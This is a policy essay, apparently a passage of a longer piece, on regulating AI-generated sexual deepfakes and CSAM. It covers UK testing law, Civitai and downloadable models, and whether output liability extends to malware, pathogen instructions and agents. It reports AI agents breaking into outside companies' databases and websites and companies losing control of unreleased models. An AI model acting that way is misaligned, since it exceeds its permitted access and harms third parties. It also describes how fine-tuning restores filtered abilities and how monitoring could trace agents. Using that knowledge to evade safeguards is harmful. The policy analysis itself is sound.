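The same rule would punish many innocent people. Someone who makes 100 lawful edits has about an 8% chance of at least three wrongful refusals, so the developer needs to review an account before suspending it. Spending 30 seconds on each of the day's 109,800 blocked edits would take employees 915 hours, or about 114 full-time shifts, and would expose many private photographs to strangers. Reviewing only accounts with several refusals or a very high score would take less time.

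### Testing for images that nobody may make

A developer can measure its filter's error rates only by trying to get forbidden images past it. For sexual deepfakes of adults, testers can use photographs of consenting volunteers or realistic faces that belong to nobody. Neither option works for CSAM, because many countries make producing it a crime whatever the purpose, so a tester who discovers that a safeguard has failed may have committed an offence by generating the image.

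In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025), a British Home Office minister, wrote that companies were "legally blocked" from testing for such images or faced "significant legal risk" if they did. He added that developers could not tell when their safeguards had failed or whether a fix had worked.

Britain's solution is to authorise particular testers. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows a minister to make regulations creating a defence for people authorised to test whether a tool was made for prohibited material or could produce it. The minister can attach conditions and fees, and make it a crime to break the conditions. The government expects to authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), according to its announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. The original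 proposal covered only CSAM, but ministers extended it to non-consensual intimate images of adults and to extreme pornography.

The power to make these regulations has been in force since 29 June 2026, but testers have no new defence until a minister uses it. By late August there was no sign that a minister had. Some of the delay may be justified. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) reported plans for an expert group to work out how to keep test images from leaking and how to protect the wellbeing of the researchers who view them. Meanwhile, the IWF found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025.

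The Act's defence can cover someone who makes or requests a sexual deepfake, or who makes or possesses a CSAM generator. But its list of offences omits section 99, which forbids making or supplying a generator of fake intimate images of adults. A researcher who adapted a downloadable model to learn how easily an offender could do the same would therefore have to argue that a reasonable person would not think the adapted model was for making such images. Ministers can add section 99 to the list by regulations.

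The British scheme does not require developers to test. Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, proposed an amendment, published by UK Parliament, that would have required providers of online services, including AI models, to assess the risk of people using them to create CSAM. Providers regulated under the Online Safety Act would have had to report any risk they found to Ofcom within two working days. The final Act does not contain this duty. When an MP asked in January about making tests compulsory, a minister replied that "no option is off the table" but promised nothing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

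For now, developers have advice instead. In December 2025, Thorn (2025) published a protocol, written with the UK's AI Security Institute, that covers training, release, hosting and moderation. Optional tests and advice will mostly reach developers that already take the problem seriously.

In the United States, the equivalent proposal is a safe harbour, which would protect people from prosecution if they test under set rules. The charity Thorn told Tech Policy Press, in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, that it would test models more if it knew which parts of the testing were legally risky. Its work on detection software is slow too, because its engineers have to wait for partners who can legally store abuse images to tell them how the software performs.

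Opponents of a testing exemption fear that offenders would pose as safety researchers. An exemption open to anyone who claimed to be testing would give every defendant an excuse. The British approach avoids most of this danger by requiring testers to get authorisation beforehand, but it lets the government decide who may examine a company's product.

A narrower bill in Congress, the PROACTIV AI Data Act, would set up a voluntary framework for finding CSAM in training datasets, according to congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*. Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim sponsored it. Cornyn says many companies do not screen their data at all because there is so much of it. The bill would give legal protection to companies that follow the guidelines in good faith, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse*. That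 could encourage screening, but it might also weaken claims by survivors whose pictures a company had missed. The bill does not cover tests of what a finished model can make, and Congress does not appear to have a bill that does.

### When the model is a file on someone's computer

Four of the six safeguards work only if the user's request passes through the developer's servers, which does not happen when someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer. The developer can include an image scanner with the download, but cannot make people use it. If testers later find a serious flaw, the developer can publish a safer version but cannot withdraw the old one.

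That leaves the safeguards the developer added before release, and Creţu and colleagues found that these do not last. They measure the security of a hosted model by how many attempts a user needs to succeed. A downloadable model is secure by their standard if restoring the missing ability takes about as much effort as training a new model. Existing models fall far short of this. After training their filtered models further on pictures of children, the researchers needed about as many attempts as with unfiltered models. Further training could restore the concept even if the original filter had been perfect. They conclude that current methods of filtering out children give hosted models limited protection and downloadable models none.

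People also use further training to make a general-purpose model specialise in one woman's face. *Deepfakes on Demand* found almost 35,000 of these adapted models publicly available, nearly all on the sharing site Civitai. People downloaded them almost 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Almost 2,400 new ones appeared in December 2024.

The study uses "deepfake" for any model meant to depict an identifiable person, so its total is not a count of tools for sexual images. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the models on Civitai as "sexy" and only 0.2% as "nude". These tags probably understate sexual use, because the site's rules gave uploaders a reason to be discreet. The number of images people made with the models is unknown, because they made them on their own machines.

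Many of the women were not famous. More than 1,000 models carried a tag for Instagram, and one person depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. Money does not seem to have been the main motive, at least on the site itself, where tips for all these models totaled about $1,500.

### Civitai and the payment companies

Civitai's rules at the time banned sexual pictures of real people from its pages but did not clearly ban models that could make them. An uploader could illustrate a model of an actress with non-sexual portraits, and people who downloaded it could then make sexual ones. Hugging Face, a larger site for sharing AI models of all kinds, prohibited content published without the consent of the person shown. In a closer study of two popular families of models, the researchers found 197 models on Hugging Face and 1,884 on Civitai that had been adapted to depict real people. The difference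 may be due as much to the sites' different users as to their rules, and Hugging Face evidently didn't enforce its rule consistently.

Civitai could enforce a rule when it tried. It banned photorealistic depictions of minors, and the researchers found no model designed to produce them. The site reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models for making CSAM and removing five to ten models a month.

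Civitai changed its policy on depictions of adults when payment companies objected. In April 2025 it tightened its rules on extreme sexual content, and in May it removed models and images depicting real people. It attributed the May removal to payment processors' requirements and to new laws, including the Take It Down Act and the EU's AI Act. It still lost its card processor that month because it continued to allow other sexual content.

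The payment companies got models removed, although the Take It Down Act only requires platforms to remove intimate images. They had this power because Civitai sold credits and subscriptions and needed a way to collect the money. But they can also use it to cut off a site over lawful pornography, as Civitai discovered.

Civitai's removal made adapted models harder to find but did not delete the copies people had already downloaded. In July 2025, 404 Media reported that users had put more than 5,000 of the removed models on Hugging Face, the other large public site. That was a small part of Civitai's former collection. Some of the rest presumably moved to private groups, where nobody has counted them.

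### Who is left for the law to reach?

The law can still hold the original developer of a downloadable model responsible, but only for what it did up to release. A rule could require the developer to filter its training data, test the model, and not publish it if it makes forbidden images on request. The European ban comes close to this, although a developer can argue that the images appeared only after somebody else made a "significant technical modification". That argument is reasonable when the other person trained the model on pornography and photographs of a colleague, but it is weaker if the developer knew how little work that would take.

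A stricter rule could ban developers from releasing powerful image models for download. This would also deny those models to artists, people who don't want to send private photographs to a company, and researchers. Creţu and colleagues, for example, needed full access to their models to discover that filtering fails. The rule would not affect Stable Diffusion and other models that people already have.

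British ministers have chosen to target the people who adapt models. The new CSAM offence applies to those who optimise a model to make abuse images and "will not criminalise AI developers", according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The factsheet describes a web page the IWF found that linked to models adapted to depict 128 named victims of child sexual abuse. Nobody makes such a model by accident, so intent should be easy to prove. The offence had not come into force by late August.

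For models of adults, the Civitai figures suggest that action against the people who adapt models could be efficient, because far fewer people upload them than download them. All the "celebrity" models on the site came from 2,804 accounts, half of which had uploaded only one. The other 1,407 accounts had uploaded 96% of the models, and a single account had uploaded 975. But the uploaders use pseudonyms and may live anywhere, and in many places adapting a model to depict a real person is not an offence. An English court would have to decide whether a model of an actress, advertised with non-sexual portraits, was for making intimate images.

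Sites that host adapted models are easier to regulate because they have names, staff and bank accounts, and they can delete thousands of files in a day. *Deepfakes on Demand* recommends that they require proof of consent for any model of a real person and ban the most active offenders. A host can check consent more easily than an image editor can, because there were tens of thousands of such models in two years, while image editors handle millions of edits a day. At the December 2024 rate, Civitai would have had to check about 80 new models a day.

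None of this affects a man who has already downloaded the model. He can make sexual deepfakes at home without using a service that could refuse his request or keep a record of it. Unless he shares an image or someone finds it, the police are unlikely to have a reason to search his computer.

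## Does the case carry over to more capable systems?

Many companies that offer image generators also sell models that write software and answer scientific questions, as well as agents that carry out computer tasks with little supervision. Some writers think the response to sexual deepfakes could be a template for controlling what these systems do. Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* suggests that if regulators can treat Grok's ability to make deepfakes as a product defect, they could next turn to models that write malware or give detailed instructions for making dangerous substances.

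### The argument in five premises

1. A legislature can define the forbidden output.
2. Somebody notices when the output appears.
3. Somebody can then limit the harm.
4. The authorities can find and reach a responsible party.
5. Developers can prevent most such outputs at a tolerable cost.

If all five premises are true, a government can forbid an output and hold people liable for it without approving models before release. A stronger premise can partly make up for a weaker one. For example, if nobody can limit the harm afterwards, the argument can succeed only if developers prevent nearly all of it.

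### One developer, four outputs

Suppose a company runs a general-purpose model on its own servers, with filters that stop 99 of every 100 deliberate attempts to misuse it. Its country has offences for users, a 48-hour takedown duty, a purpose ban, a capability ban with strict liability like Minnesota's, and a duty to have adequate safeguards like the European Union's. The developer and the laws stay the same, but the laws apply in turn to four outputs:

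- **An intimate image.** A man asks for a nude of a colleague and gets one.
- **Malware.** He asks for a program that locks a hospital's files until it pays, and the program works.
- **Pathogen instructions.** He asks how to produce a dangerous pathogen and gets instructions that would work.
- **An agent's action.** He asks an agent for a market report, and it breaks into another company's database to get the figures.

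Break-ins like the agent's have already happened. By October 2026, AI companies had disclosed several cases in which their models hacked outside companies and government websites, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

### Defining the output

A judge can compare a sexual deepfake with the words of a statute, but malware is harder to recognise. A security firm testing a hospital's defences with permission may use the same program as an extortionist, so a judge can't tell from the code alone whether anyone has done wrong.

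That difference is smaller than it seems, because a picture doesn't show whether its subject consented either, so deepfake laws make the lack of consent part of the offence. Hacking laws treat the lack of permission the same way. The main American statute, from 1986, punishes access to a computer "without authorization". The agent's break-in is the easiest of the three new cases to define, since it would plainly be a crime if a person had done it deliberately.

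The larger difference is how much legitimate use a developer must give up to comply. Few people lose anything of value if it refuses to undress people in real photographs, but refusing to write any code that exploits a security flaw also turns away the people who find and repair flaws. Just Security calls such dual use "a poor defense" when the harmful use is foreseeable and severe, and proportionate controls could reduce it. It notes that explosives have legitimate uses too, but nobody may sell them as consumer products. Mining companies can still buy explosives, and a developer could similarly reserve its strongest hacking tools for customers whose identity and work it has checked. The European ban already takes this approach to nudity by letting companies sell tools for making nudes of adults whose consent they can demonstrate.

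Pathogen instructions are the hardest to define. Much of the underlying biology is in textbooks, so the law has to specify how much help is too much, and a court would need expert testimony to decide whether an answer crossed that line. American law also protects a good deal of technical writing. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let relatives of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded for the purposes of the ruling that it meant to help murderers, whereas the developer in this example had no such intent.

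### Noticing that it has happened

Deepfake laws rely heavily on victims to report images, which works badly when the maker keeps the image private. Victims are an even less reliable source of information about the other outputs. A hospital that loses its files to a malicious program will know within hours, but it won't know which model wrote the program. Pathogen instructions may remain unknown outside the developer until somebody uses them. A company may never find out that an AI agent has entered its database.

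A duty to report incidents could fill the gap, because the developer has records of what its model did. On 9 October 2026 the White House's new AI task force told companies that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and threatened unspecified consequences if they did not (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

Self-reporting is weak because the company that has the information also has the most to lose by disclosing it. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that many AI laboratories reveal too little about their tests and safety measures for outsiders to verify their claims or establish liability when something goes wrong. In a letter to the Senate published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups accuses the companies of not being fully open about incidents in which they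 lost control of unreleased models. A law on outputs is particularly weak here because an unreleased model has no customers to complain about it.

Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the evaluation group Apollo Research, told senators that the law should require companies to have evaluators on the inside while they develop models and use them internally. He also wants developers to preserve agents' "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out as it works, so that investigators can trace what an agent did and why. If both were adopted, the second premise could hold about as well for agents as for images on a public platform.

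### Limiting the harm afterwards

Taking down a sexual deepfake is an imperfect remedy because people have already seen it, but it does stop the audience from growing. After a malware attack, a hospital can restore its files from backups and software companies can fix the flaw that the malware exploited, though the malware may have reached thousands of other victims first. The owner of a database can lock out an AI agent but can't take back data it has already copied. Once somebody has read instructions for making a pathogen, deleting them achieves almost nothing.

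This matters a great deal for liability, as some invented numbers show. Suppose people make 10,000 deliberate attempts a year to get each output, so that 100 succeed. If each image causes $20,000 in harm, the yearly total is $2 million, which the developer can easily pay. Now suppose that only one successful request for pathogen instructions in 10,000 leads to an outbreak, but that the outbreak costs $1 trillion:

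expected harm = 100 × 1/10,000 × $1 trillion = $10 billion a year

If the developer is worth $100 billion, it can pay at most a tenth of the cost of an outbreak. Its expected liability is then $1 billion a year, so it has a financial reason to spend only about a tenth of what the risk would justify on prevention.

Supporters of output rules have a good reply from deepfake law, which makes the image itself the offence, whether or not the victim loses her job over it. A legislature could likewise fine the developer for each set of instructions, without waiting for an outbreak. In the example, a fine of $100 million for each of the 100 successes would equal the expected harm, and the company could pay it. But the regulator has to discover the instructions first. If it finds only one set in ten, the fine would have to be $1 billion to have the same effect. The argument can therefore still hold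 if the third premise is false, provided that the second is nearly always true.

### Finding somebody responsible

A user who makes a sexual deepfake chooses the victim, which makes him an obvious person to punish if the police investigate. South Korean police solved 80% of recorded deepfake offences in one year. That rate would be hard to match for malware, because people who use it for extortion often live abroad.

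With the agent, the user is not guilty at all, because the man asked for a market report. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee in September that hacking laws could be hard to apply to agents because prosecutors may have to prove intent, a standard written for humans. Civil claims have other problems. Victoria University of Wellington's *Sexualised deepfakes on X are a sign of things to come* (2026) notes that responsibility for deepfakes is often split among the user, the platform and the developer, and that privacy investigations in New Zealand can take years and usually bring little compensation.

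More capable systems are easier to regulate in another respect. Operators of undressing apps use false addresses to hide, whereas the companies that train the most advanced models are few, large and well known. This advantage lasts only while those companies keep the models on their own servers.

Even with downloadable models, though, there are far fewer original developers than apps. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) puts the number of undressing programs built on open-source face-swapping models at nearly 200. For *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), Kamachee, Casper and colleagues searched three sexual forums on Reddit for ten popular families of downloadable video models. Two of the families, one from Alibaba and one from Stability AI, accounted for 86% of the results. The searches covered sexual video in general, not only deepfakes, but they suggest that decisions at a handful of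 companies affect most of what others make with downloadable models. It is unclear whether a Minnesota court could collect a fine from a Chinese company that gives its model away.

### Preventing most of it

Two image models released in 2022 provide a rough natural experiment. In April, OpenAI released DALL-E 2, which it ran on its own servers. It had filtered sexual images out of the training data, and it checked both requests and results. Testers later got some sexual content out of the model, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it to make sexual deepfakes of particular people at scale. In August 2022, Stability AI let the public download Stable Diffusion with a filter that users could switch off, and people built many deepfake tools on it.

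The comparison is imperfect because the two models differed in openness as well as safeguards, and people who wanted deepfakes had little reason to struggle with DALL-E 2 once an easier tool existed. It still supports the researchers' claim that making misuse harder reduces harm even when it can't prevent every case. Grok's restrictions in January also cut the number of images within days.

That reasoning depends on who the users are. Blocking most attempts is a reasonable standard for sexual deepfakes because many of the people who make them are casual users, and some will give up after a refusal. It is a poor standard for pathogens, since someone who wants to produce one is presumably determined, and a filter that misses one attempt in 100 will probably fail if that person keeps trying.

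The burden on lawful users also changes. Suppose the developer receives 10 million requests a day, of which ten seek pathogen instructions. A filter that catches 99% of these and wrongly blocks 1% of everything else would stop about 10,000 lawful requests for each forbidden one. If the developer first picked out the requests about biology and filtered only those, and they were 1% of the total, the filter would block about 100 lawful requests for each forbidden one. This would inconvenience students and biologists, but most people would probably think it worthwhile given what the filter prevents. Narrowing by subject helps less with malware, because programming is one of the main uses of these models.

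Filtering requests does not help with the agent, because the request was innocent. The developer has to train the agent not to break in, or monitor each of its actions and stop it in time. There is no agreed way to measure how well either works. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects to OpenAI's proposed federal framework, arguing that the framework's evaluations of severe risks and its outside audits rely on methods "that do not yet exist". A court deciding whether an agent's safeguards were "adequate" under a European-style law would face the same difficulty.

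### Which tools still work

The table applies each law to the same developer. The entries are judgments about how the laws would probably work, since no court has tested most of these combinations.

| Tool | Intimate image | Malware | Pathogen instructions | Agent's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User offences | Work if police investigate | Work against users within reach | Help only if police learn of the plan early | Fail unless the user was at fault |
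| Takedown | Limits the audience | Slows sharing, but doesn't stop an attack | Almost useless | Does not apply |
| Purpose ban | Covers undressing apps | Covers tools sold to criminals | Covers very little, as few sellers would advertise | Does not apply |
| Capability ban | Works, at some cost to lawful images | Also disarms defenders | Strongest case, if the law can define the ability | Bans most agents that can program |
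| Safeguard duty | Works for models on the developer's servers | Works partly, with checks on customers | Must demand near-perfection | Depends on tests that are still immature |

Legislatures first responded to deepfakes with user offences and takedown rules, which help least in the pathogen and agent cases. A ban on tools built for a harmful purpose does not cover a developer that never intended the harm. The remaining options are to make developers liable or to require checks before release.

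### Who should be liable?

xAI, which has sued some of its users, comes closest to arguing that only users should be liable. Miers would excuse a company whose reasonable safeguards a user had deliberately defeated, and British ministers chose not to prosecute developers whose models other people adapt to make CSAM. This approach blames the person who made the decision and spares general-purpose tools. It works tolerably for images and malware when police can find the user, but it leaves nobody to answer for the agent.

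Senator Josh Hawley wants companies to be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Recklessness roughly means ignoring a known serious risk. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that a bill introduced by Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. In the example, the developer would probably be reckless if its own tests had shown the agent breaking into databases and it released the agent anyway. If it had never run such tests, its ignorance might protect it, which would give developers a reason not to test.

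Ohm's proposal of strict liability for developers removes that incentive because the company pays whether or not it knew. For agents, the payment could equal the damage done to the company whose database the agent entered, which would avoid most of the problems caused by Minnesota's very large penalties.

Others, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, support holding developers financially responsible but argue that current liability laws would work better than new rules. Ben Hayum, of the think tank CNAS, told Eastland that it is unsettled whether AI companies have a legal duty to secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they ask. The undecided suits over Grok support his point. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties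 to sue developers over harm that agents cause (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

Supporters of testing or approval before release doubt that lawsuits come soon enough. The coalition that wrote to the Senate wants the government to set safety standards and require independent audits. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), the California senator Adam Schiff favours "truly independent monitors" inside the companies. The Grok affair is a useful example for supporters of these measures, because even a simple test before X added its photo-editing feature should have revealed the danger.

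An examiner could easily test whether a system makes sexual deepfakes by submitting a photograph, typing a sentence and looking at the result. No check that simple would show that an agent will never break into a database, and an approval based on a poor test could reassure people without making them safer. Several Republicans at the Senate hearing also worried that regulation would let China get ahead. For images and most malware, developer liability therefore seems the better first resort, since the harm is limited and a company can pay for it. The case for checks before release is strongest for pathogens, where even an imperfect test is better than waiting for evidence of harm.

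### The bills before Congress

The main proposals for frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, mostly don't follow deepfake law's approach. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that were before Congress in early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

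| Proposal | What it mainly regulates | Main requirement | Closest rule on deepfakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Companies | Independent evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Risk assessments under the EU's Digital Services Act |
| MONITOR Act | Systems | Approval before release | None |
| SAFE AI Act | Systems and companies | Government standards, and evaluators inside companies | The EU's safeguard duty |
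| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Outputs, in the form of hacking | Liability after the event | User offences and the suits against xAI |
| Sanders's bill | Systems | Permanent ban on superintelligence | Minnesota's capability ban |

A deepfake law defines a kind of picture. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, which summarizes an earlier draft by Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, lists definitions of "catastrophic risk", "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". A regulator can apply a law with such definitions before anything has gone wrong, but has to judge a risk instead of pointing to an output.

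Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. As introduced, the bill placed more duties on larger developers, including audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Scaling duties this way makes sense while only large companies can train the most capable models. But the experience with undressing apps suggests that such a rule could miss small businesses that adapt someone else's downloadable model for a harmful purpose.

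Schiff's MONITOR Act is a licensing law. Hashim and colleagues note that it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The Act relies least on the first four premises, since the government acts before there is an output to define or notice, but it depends entirely on examiners' ability to predict what a model will do.

The SAFE AI Act combines more of the approaches than the others do. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them, even internally, which would deal with incidents that no customer could report. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so in this respect the bill does regulate outputs. This liability would cover the agent's break-in without proof of what the user or the company intended. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*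 (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, adds that violations would carry civil penalties and that the government could stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. Most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Platforms had 12 months to prepare for the Take It Down Act's removal duty, a much simpler task.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Like Minnesota's ban, it would prohibit a capability regardless of the developer's purpose. But lawmakers would have to define superintelligence before anyone had built it, while Minnesota had existing examples of the forbidden images.

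Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that a separate draft by Senate negotiators would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. If Congress had passed a similar override for deepfake laws before 2026, Minnesota might not have been able to try its ban.

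### Is intimate imagery too unusual a case?

A sceptic could argue that the lessons regulators have learned from sexual deepfakes do not apply elsewhere. These images have identifiable victims and almost no lawful value, and an ordinary person can recognise them. Governments also agreed that such images were harmful long before AI could make them. Just Security attributes the quick response to Grok largely to that agreement, and expects slower progress on long-term risks such as AI's effects on jobs and on what people believe.

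Hacking is already a crime, and hardly anyone defends helping strangers to produce pathogens, so agreement that the conduct is wrong does not really set images apart from the outputs in the thought experiment. The sceptic's points about victims and lawful value are stronger, because they support the second and fifth premises, which weaken most for malware, pathogens and agents.

If regulators fail in an unusually easy case, they may also fail in harder ones. Vergnolle reasons this way, asking what regulators can achieve against disinformation or addictive design if they can't enforce the law over CSAM. The inference is sound only if the easy and hard cases share the same causes of failure, and they probably share some. Investigations of X have been slow and under pressure from Washington, and Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025. The NYU Stern Center for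 Business and Human Rights' *The Grok Nudify Controversy* adds that authorities in different countries are tackling the same harms in isolation, which would be at least as serious a problem with malware.

Other causes have so far been specific to deepfakes. Teenagers make them for fun, anonymous operators sell them for cents, and the software runs on a home computer. Frontier models need data centres and very large budgets, so regulators have far fewer companies to watch and can inspect models before release. But that advantage can disappear quickly once a developer releases a comparable model for download. Stable Diffusion, a downloadable model that generates photorealistic images, came out only four months after DALL-E 2.
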